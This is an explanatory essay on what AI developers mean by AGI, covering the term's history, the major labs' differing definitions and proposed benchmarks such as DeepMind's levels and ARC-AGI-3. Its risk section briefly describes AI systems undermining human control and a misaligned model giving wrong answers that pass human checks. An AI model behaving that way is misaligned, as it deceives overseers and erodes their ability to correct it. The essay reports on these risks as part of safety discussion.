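# Should AI developers pursue artificial general intelligence, and what do they mean by it?

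## What is AGI, and why is building it disputed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. People disagree about how wide the range has to be, which humans set the standard, and whether anyone has built such a system yet. Several companies say they intend to build it. METR's *AGI*, a short brief from a group that tests AI models, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pursues much the same thing under another name.

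In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that, according to Capital Brief, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have continued competing to build more capable systems. According to Fortune (2025), Altman's explanation is that if OpenAI does not move quickly, someone else will, and AI could end up controlled by people who care less about its social consequences. Judging whether this is a good reason requires some idea of what the companies are trying to build, and they have never agreed on that.

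### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland was, as far as anyone has found, the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence". His paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) is mostly about weapons. Gubrud worried that self-copying machines, or factories run entirely by AI, would let a country multiply its arsenal very fast, so rivals would rush to arm first and perhaps to strike first. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle.

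Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind later objected, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, that this definition refers to the workings of the brain as well as to what a system can do. The objection is only half fair, because Gubrud went on to write that such systems need not imitate the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace people at the task. When another DeepMind team, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quoted the definition in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they left out the words "industrial or military".

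Hardly anyone noticed the phrase in 1997, and a second group later came up with it independently. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about machines with abilities as broad as a human's. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the existing term, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's AI was weak, which seemed disrespectful to people who had built systems as good as the chess machine Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

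Accounts of the episode differ a little. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Peter Voss, another researcher in the circle, told an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, also includes Pei Wang and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the discussion. Goertzel's version is probably the most trustworthy on the main point, since he credits someone else. Gubrud said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the phrase first, and the others checked and found that he had.

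Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) introduced the term in *Artificial general intelligence* as a name for a body of work that had kept "a very low profile". Under the book's definition, a system must have some self-understanding and self-control, and be able to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was made. The definition does not include a comparison with human beings, which is now central to nearly every definition of AGI.

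Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the people who adopted the term "AGI" thought the field had become too focused on single tasks such as chess and wanted it to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, found the term insulting. In her view, it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, and some of the work dismissed as "narrow" later helped advance machine intelligence.

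For years only a small community used this vocabulary, and with slight embarrassment. A profile carried by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, describes Hassabis hesitating mid-sentence before saying "AGI" on a stage in San Francisco in August 2010. He and Legg co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI later included AGI in its mission statement. By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was welcoming reporters to the "AGI era", though Huxiu reports that he also called AGI more of a spiritual concept. Amodei avoids the term because it sounds to him like science fiction, and says "powerful AI" instead.

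### Breadth and skill

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating how many kinds of task a system can do, which Morris and colleagues call "generality", with how well it does them, which they call "performance". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, were general but weak. They would attempt almost anything and did much of it badly. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, writes that a poor chess program is narrow and weak, Deep Blue was narrow and strong, and AGI is supposed to be general and strong.

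Breadth and skill can vary separately, but breadth still has to be measured at some level of skill. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard. If p(t) is the percentage of skilled adults whom a system equals or beats at task t, then its breadth at standard q is the share of tasks for which p(t) is at least q. This share can only shrink or stay the same as q rises. For example, ChatGPT in 2023 was general when compared with an unskilled person, but it matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple coding and fell short at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore also listed models of its kind among the narrow systems.

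Some researchers think breadth is enough for a system to count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI. Agüera y Arcas explained to Musser that predicting the next word of a text takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that once a machine has language, there is no fixed limit to what a person can ask of it. Morris and colleagues replied that models that write code or do mathematics unreliably are not yet good enough at these tasks for their generality to count. The disagreement is about how to define AGI, and both sides could agree on what the models of 2023 could do.

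Breadth also comes in degrees. The scheme of Morris and colleagues has several levels of skill but only two of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead.

Nearly everyone still draws the line at the human level, which Goertzel told Musser is "an arbitrary point". Todd agrees that both scales are continuous but sees a practical reason for the choice. An AI with gaps that people must fill remains a tool that makes those people more productive, whereas an AI that can do almost everything a person can do could work on its own and would be more like an addition to the labour force. This is a good reason to care about the human level, but it leaves open which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison. In contract law, for example, it is easy to beat a randomly chosen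 adult, but someone hiring a lawyer would care whether the AI could beat a lawyer.

### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, whereas AGI only has to match people. AI Futures, a forecasting group whose definitions Todd quotes, defines "far" as a gap between the system and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This is more exact than most attempts, but it assumes there is a scale for measuring such gaps.

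In ordinary use, the ideas of AGI and superintelligence have merged. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, defines both terms as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. Morris and colleagues would apply the term "Competent AGI" to a system with the skills of a median accountant, lawyer and programmer, and of the median practitioner in most other mental work, but such a system would fall far short of the Marine Corps article's definition.

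There is a good reason for blurring human-level and superhuman AI, because the step from one to the other may be short. Gubrud argued in 1997 that reproducing human intelligence probably means surpassing it, because a machine does not tire and its makers can copy it without twenty years of schooling. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI at the human level. They also find it plausible that AI systems will take over AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. They expect capabilities to grow without sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go in, but progress could still be very fast in calendar time.

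The distinction matters because a safety plan for AGI may not work for superintelligence. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that equal or beat 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new dangers of superintelligence to future work. If AI research speeds itself up as they describe, a developer might have little time to do that work.

### What could go wrong

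Loss of control is the danger that AI systems come to operate beyond human oversight. METR's brief includes both people gradually handing over decisions and ceasing to check, and a system actively undermining their control.

The usual answer to this danger is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, in a loose sense of "knowingly" that includes biases learned in training. Their example is a model that gives wrong answers that pass human checks, even though it has the information to tell they are wrong. If an AI agent burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, that is a mistake rather than misalignment, and it needs different remedies. Misalignment is harder to catch, because a system becomes harder to supervise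 the further its abilities exceed the supervisor's. Google DeepMind therefore plans to train the model to have the right aims and, in case that fails, to monitor it and restrict its access, as a firm would with an employee it did not trust.

Even perfect alignment would not remove the danger of misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that preventing misalignment can conflict with preventing misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its users ask is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. According to the paper, alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Both loss of control and misuse feature in arguments about existential risk,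 the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

AGI could concentrate power even if no machine rebels and no criminal misuses one. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and workers, who get tired and sometimes refuse orders. Gubrud pointed out that a fully automated military could be "ordered into action without delay or resistance", and he feared "feudal concentrations of wealth in the hands of technoindustrialists".

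He also expected wage labour to disappear as a foundation of the economy. METR is more cautious about economic disruption. People still disagree about whether AGI would depress wages or cause mass unemployment. The outcome depends on how fast firms adopt it, on regulation, and on whether anyone still wants to pay for human work when AI labour is abundant.

Haste could make all of this worse. Shah and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom on safety" under competitive pressure. They also think plain AI mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary engineering practices such as testing can catch mistakes. That judgement holds only if developers take the time to test, and competition gives them a reason to test less.

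### Which system?

These dangers depend on different AI capabilities. Mass unemployment would require a system that does most jobs acceptably and cheaply. A system that excels at biology could help someone make a weapon even if it could do nothing else. METR notes that the severe risks could appear to a lesser degree before AGI, and Todd notes that an AI could transform science without being very general.

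The claim that labs should or should not build AGI is therefore unclear until the speaker says which system they mean. Suppose one person wants companies to build AGI, meaning software as good as a median professional at most desk work, and another wants them to stop, meaning something that outthinks all of humanity. They may not disagree at all. Anyone who accepts Agüera y Arcas's usage, however, must conclude that the plea not to build AGI came years too late.

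Some critics doubt that AGI is a real thing to argue about. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) writes that a machine smarter than people and able to do everything is a dream and "not a technology". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, and that AGI is "a very good marketing slogan". These critics may be right about the word, but companies are still building AI systems, and one can ask whether they should build any particular one.

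*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions, and Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of them. No neutral body exists to settle on one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits DeepMind's levels with treating generality explicitly, but notes that the choice of tests, the certification of results and any later revision remain tied to DeepMind. Todd prefers to avoid the term where possible and name the ability in question, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work at a skilled person's cost, though he admits this is much less catchy. As long as developers keep using the term "AGI", an argument about whether they should build it has to start from what each of them means.

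## How do the leading developers define AGI?

### OpenAI

OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company and its leaders have described AGI in at least four ways since 2018. The best known description is in OpenAI's April 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do better than people rather than just match them, and must work without step-by-step direction, but it may fail at a large minority of jobs. The Charter leaves open which humans the system must outperform and whether manual work counts. Nursing, building and cooking are all economically valuable, so if manual work counts, whether software alone could do "most" work depends on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

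Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to measuring general intelligence by economic value. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she points out that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and asks why any of this should set the threshold for general intelligence. Prices also change. If AI makes translation almost free, anyone counting valuable work at current prices would drop translation from the total just as machines mastered it. Using the wages of a fixed year would solve this, but the Charter does not name one.

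A year later, when OpenAI set up a new legal structure to raise capital, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*. Read strictly, this is a weaker requirement, though they may not have intended a change. In February 2023, Altman made a bigger change in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. Johnson asks which humans this version refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with what tools.

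In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization. Executives reportedly said OpenAI was at the first level but close to the second, which they described as solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the scale did not include AGI. AGI could be the fourth level, the fifth, or one that OpenAI had not yet listed.

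In a Bloomberg interview summarised in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman said that some people would call each of the five levels AGI, and that he hoped the levels would be more informative than a yes or no. They probably are, but they measure more than one thing. A system can take actions while reasoning badly, so it could in one sense reach the third level before it had properly reached the second.

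In the same January 2025 interview, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". That month he also wrote, as TIME reported, that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning towards superintelligence. In *Three Observations*, a post from February 2025, he called the term "weakly defined" and said it generally meant a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This bar is much lower than the Charter's because it replaces "outperform" with "at human level" and "most" with "many". A system as good as people in twenty office professions would meet it, but could still be far from outperforming humans at most paid work.

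Altman was soon more dismissive. That summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). He later suggested that AGI might already have arrived, with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. This suggestion makes sense only under one of the looser definitions, because people would have noticed machines outperforming them at most paid work. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission and kept the word AGI without defining it.

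By September 2026 Altman was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports, while OpenAI's president, Brockman, announced the AGI era. When reporters asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's official definition is still the one in its Charter.

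### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) defines AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system can meet this definition without surpassing humans or doing physical work. It also doesn't need to act independently, since the post treats that ability as something developers can add to AGI.

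The post accompanied the safety plan by Shah and colleagues, which sets a higher bar for AGI, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. According to AINews, the plan's tasks include metacognitive skills such as learning how to learn. Some of the same people worked on both documents, yet a system as good as an ordinary professional at most desk work could count as AGI under the post's definition and fall well short of the plan's.

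Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", as quoted by Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, in *The term AGI is almost useless*. This is stricter than definitions that say "most", because a system that lacks even one ordinary mental ability would not qualify. But a system with an average person's skill at everything might meet his definition and fail the safety plan's, unless by "humans" he means humanity at its best, in which case the system would also have to do what Einstein did.

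### Anthropic

Amodei set out what he means by "powerful AI" in an essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes a system with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
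- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carry them out alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies on the hardware used for training, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate.

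Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That level of skill is well above most definitions of AGI and close to superintelligence. The list also covers the cost of running the system, which the other definitions leave out. A model as clever as Amodei describes would not be powerful AI if its owner could afford to run only ten copies. Including cost makes sense if the concern is how fast the world might change, because ten brilliant scientists would have much less effect than ten million.

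*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann prefers a different idea, "transformative AI", which he ties to an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI and it does the work. AI becomes transformative when it can pass for jobs that together account for at least half of all pay.

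The weighting matters a good deal. In an economy of 100 workers where 30 earn $100,000 and 70 earn $40,000, the 30 receive $3 million of the $5.8 million total, or about 52 percent. An AI that could replace only them would meet Mann's standard, even if no AI could do the jobs of the other 70 percent of workers. Fletcher and Khan also report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has used a standard based on one profession, suggesting that some models have already reached a kind of AGI because Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

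### Other developers

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta's long-term goal was "building full general intelligence". This would require advances in reasoning, planning and coding, according to *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (O'Brien, 2024). *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) notes that Zuckerberg also admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition". In July 2025 he changed the goal to "personal superintelligence", an AI that helps each person pursue their own aims, and contrasted it with a central system that automates all valuable work. He explained whom the system is for, but not how capable it has to be.

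Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in 2025 that people often see AGI as "the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks". He proposed building "humanist superintelligence" instead, meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and works within limits, often on a particular problem such as medical diagnosis. Such a system could diagnose disease better than any doctor and still not be general. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, uses economic growth of 10 percent a year as his standard, which METR lists among the economic definitions of AGI. Growth depends on investment, regulation and how quickly firms adopt new tools, as well as on what AI can do, so AGI could exist for years before anyone recognised it by this test.

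In 2024, Musk, who had founded xAI the year before, suggested defining AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, and he expected it within about two years. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, however, he claims that GPT-4 and two related models had already achieved a form of AGI. These positions are consistent only if he is using two different definitions.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 definition, left to co-found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company plans only one product, a safe superintelligence, and its founding statement gives no test for when it is finished. DeepSeek wants to create the first true AGI, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, which finds that aim as unclear as those of its American competitors. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting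 point and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

The table compares the statements that are specific enough to compare.

| Statement | Which humans | Which tasks | Physical work | Autonomy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Not stated | Most economically valuable work | Unclear | High | OpenAI's board |
| Altman, OpenAI (2023) | Not stated | "Generally smarter" | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's board |
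| Altman, OpenAI (2025) | "Human level" | Many fields | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, post (2025) | Not stated | Most cognitive tasks | No | Not required | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, safety plan (2025) | Top 1% of skilled adults | Wide range of non-physical tasks | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Not stated | All cognitive abilities | No | Not stated | Not stated |
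| Amodei, Anthropic (2024) | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Only through a computer | Days or weeks of work alone | Not stated |
| Mann, Anthropic (2025) | Workers whom employers would hire | Jobs earning half of all pay | Not stated | Enough to hold a job | Employers |
| Suleyman, Microsoft (2025) | Not stated | All tasks | Yes, if read literally | Not stated | Not stated |
| Musk, xAI (2024) | The smartest human | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

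The last column has the fewest entries. O'Brien reported in 2024 that OpenAI had let its nonprofit board decide when the company had attained AGI, a decision that would have cut Microsoft off from the resulting technology. Mann's test would leave the decision to employers, who have no obvious reason to favour one answer. In most other cases, a company could announce AGI whenever it liked, and nobody would have the authority to overrule it.

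### Why do the definitions differ?

Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mostly suit the finances of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement around them. They say the vagueness helps companies attract investment and avoid accountability. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. Fletcher and Khan similarly call the companies' definitions "political instruments", because the wording affects what outsiders measure and which problems a company can put off.

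There is decent evidence for this. Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare that it had achieved AGI. If that is right, commercial considerations affected even the company's research on measurement. Having AGI as a stated goal also helps with hiring. Jiaxuan You of the University of Illinois told O'Brien that many researchers would choose a well-funded institute that aims at AGI over an old-fashioned one. Amazon retitled the head scientist of its Alexa voice assistant as head scientist for AGI.

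Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also sees a commercial motive in the move away from the term "AGI". He told Goldman that Altman's complaints about the term were a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models, and compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug.

Commercial interest explains when companies use the term AGI more convincingly than it explains why their definitions differ. It fits almost any position. A company that declares AGI could be promoting its product, one that denies AGI could be protecting a contract, and one that calls the word meaningless could be avoiding regulation. Altman has at different times done something close to each, so nobody could have predicted from his commercial interest which definition he would choose. OpenAI also published its Charter before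 Microsoft first invested in it. And researchers with no model to sell disagree at least as much. Fletcher and Khan contrast three academic definitions of intelligence: achieving goals in many environments, adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources, and learning new skills efficiently.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* looks for the cause of disagreement about AGI in the concept of intelligence. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some terms, such as those for moral and artistic merit, are "essentially contested". Competent speakers never stop arguing about them, because using them is partly a way of praising something, and facts alone can't settle what deserves praise. According to the paper, intelligence has several of the features Gallie described: calling something intelligent is a compliment, intelligence has many parts that people can rank differently,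 new cases lead people to revise their standards, and the rival camps know that they disagree.

If this account is right, better evidence about AI systems will not end the argument, and so far it has not. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, their critics largely agreed about what the model could do but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told O'Brien that twenty years earlier people would happily have accepted such a system as generally intelligent, but "now that AI can do that, people want to change the test". Johnson's complaint about economic value is also a dispute over what should count, and no benchmark could resolve it.

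But AGI fits Gallie's account only partly. He also required the disputants to share an example that they all accept as genuine, and the paper leaves open whether they do. The human mind is the obvious candidate, though Alison Gopnik denies that even people have general intelligence. More importantly, many of the differences in the table are only choices of threshold, such as whether to require "most" tasks or "all", or the median adult or the top one percent. Google DeepMind issued two such thresholds together, apparently without any philosophical disagreement, and could have avoided confusion by giving them different names.

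Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has offered a simpler explanation, that a target looks sharp from a distance and blurs as one approaches it. Toner develops a similar idea in more detail, arguing that AGI was always a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, the differences between them hardly mattered, and everyone could tell roughly which direction the word pointed in. Current systems are inside the cloud, so they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

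Toner's argument depends on AI abilities being uneven. AI can be excellent at one mental task and poor at another that people find no harder, so it may satisfy one definition of AGI years before it satisfies the next. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

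This account best explains why the disagreement became so noticeable when it did. OpenAI's 2018 and 2023 definitions always differed, but this mattered little while no system came near meeting either. It explains less about superintelligence, which Toner thinks is still far enough away for the word to be useful. Meta already uses the word for a personal assistant, Microsoft for a bounded system that may work in a single field, and Safe Superintelligence for a product it has barely described. The word has become vague even though superintelligence is still distant, and branding seems a better explanation for that.

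### Can a vague goal still be useful?

A vague goal can still direct research. Toner herself points out that love, justice and freedom are useful concepts even though they are fuzzy. Pei Wang told O'Brien that the early AGI researchers wanted to build a thinking machine rather than tools. They could see that a better spam filter wouldn't serve that goal without agreeing on what would count as reaching it. Similarly, a researcher can work on a model's poor memory or unreliable planning without deciding whether fixing it would complete AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI both began with this goal, and their record suggests that its vagueness was no great obstacle, although their money and computing power may explain more of their success.

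Now that general systems exist, the term "AGI" is less useful as a goal than it was. Toner imagines a conversation in which one person uses it for a 2025 chatbot with access to tools, another for an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third for a conscious copy of the human brain. Like Todd, she would rather people named the milestone they have in mind. Her examples include AI that adapts as well as a human worker and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A laboratory could aim at either, and outsiders would better understand what it was attempting.

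Making promises about AGI requires a more precise definition than researching it does. OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This specifies the odds and the deadline, but nobody can estimate the chance of success without first deciding what would count as AGI.

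## Can AGI be measured, and has it been reached?

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how close a system is to AGI. Some score how well it does in many environments, or how many tasks it does as well as skilled people. Others check whether it has the full set of human mental abilities, or measure how quickly it learns new skills. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, does extremely well by one of these standards, falls short by others, and cannot be measured by the oldest.

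### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Todd quotes them. They also expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and each μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives rewards for success. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment. The sum runs over every such environment that a program could reproduce.

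An agent can earn points in any environment, but simpler ones count for more. Mastering a game that fits in a 10-bit program is worth 2^(−10), or 1/1024, which is four times as much as mastering one that needs 12 bits. A chess program would earn points in chess but very few elsewhere.

Nobody can calculate the result, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every environment. The length of that program also depends on the programming language, so people who chose different languages might rank the same two agents differently. Even a perfect calculation wouldn't show where AGI begins, because the formula doesn't compare agents with humans. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, lists a more practical related test, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's "anytime" test. It puts agents into automatically generated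 environments and allows for agents that work at different speeds.

### DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems in a grid by skill and breadth. The rows are levels of skill, mostly set by comparison with adults who have the skill in question, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples in the grid date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
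|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

There is also a level 0, "No AI", for software such as a calculator.

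A system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most mental tasks, so it can do much worse on the rest. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 10th percentile on the other 40. It would be a Virtuoso AGI, although nine in ten skilled people would beat it on those 40 tasks.

Morris and colleagues discussed what a good set of tests should look like but did not supply the 100 tasks. They left that to later work, so placing a system on the grid is an informed guess. Todd, writing before Astra's release, noted that the paper's 2025 update still put current systems in the Emerging row. He agreed, because the models of the time were worse than almost all humans at some ordinary things. They could not manage a project lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and they often failed at simple web navigation. DeepMind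 has since moved towards more detailed testing, and Huxiu reports that the company now divides general ability into ten cognitive dimensions.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by 33 researchers, takes a similar approach. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well.

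Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percent, and most divide into smaller parts. General knowledge, for instance, has five parts worth 2 percent each, and one of its questions is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. A system must score 100 percent to count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
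| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one has recently learned. One of its tests is whether a system keeps applying a correction over time without a reminder. A full score on memory storage would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 67 percent if its other scores stayed the same. If it instead got full scores on everything except memory storage, its total would be 90 percent.

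That 90 percent would be misleading, because an employee who forgot every conversation by the next morning could not do most jobs, however good their mathematics. Adding up the scores lets ten points in one ability make up for ten points missing in another, but real work usually requires several abilities at once. Multiplying the scores would overcorrect, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, hiding the progress between them. The separate scores are more informative than the total, which is safest to use at 100 percent, when no ability is missing.

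A deeper problem with borrowing a human test is that the ten abilities are groupings found in people, and nobody has shown that machine abilities group in the same way. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a profile that would be very strange in a healthy adult. Repeating a long string of digits is evidence about a person's other abilities, but it may not be evidence about a machine's.

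Hendrycks and colleagues also say they are measuring human-level AI, "not economy-level AI". They leave out specialised professional know-how and physical skills, so a system could in principle score 100 percent and still lack the know-how to do an accountant's job. Todd suspects that 100 percent would not be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test.

### Learning new skills

The researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system that skill with enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests he devised, therefore counts a system as AGI only if it can learn everything people can, just as efficiently.

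ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 small, turn-based, game-like environments that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only very basic knowledge, and humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize compares how many actions a system and a person need, and its *Leaderboard* shows each system's score alongside its cost.

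The first AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. In the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reported with some surprise that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on how ARC Prize ran the test.

The difference was in the "harness", the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves an OpenAI model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. With the standard harness, Astra lost its hidden reasoning between requests and had to rely on its notes.

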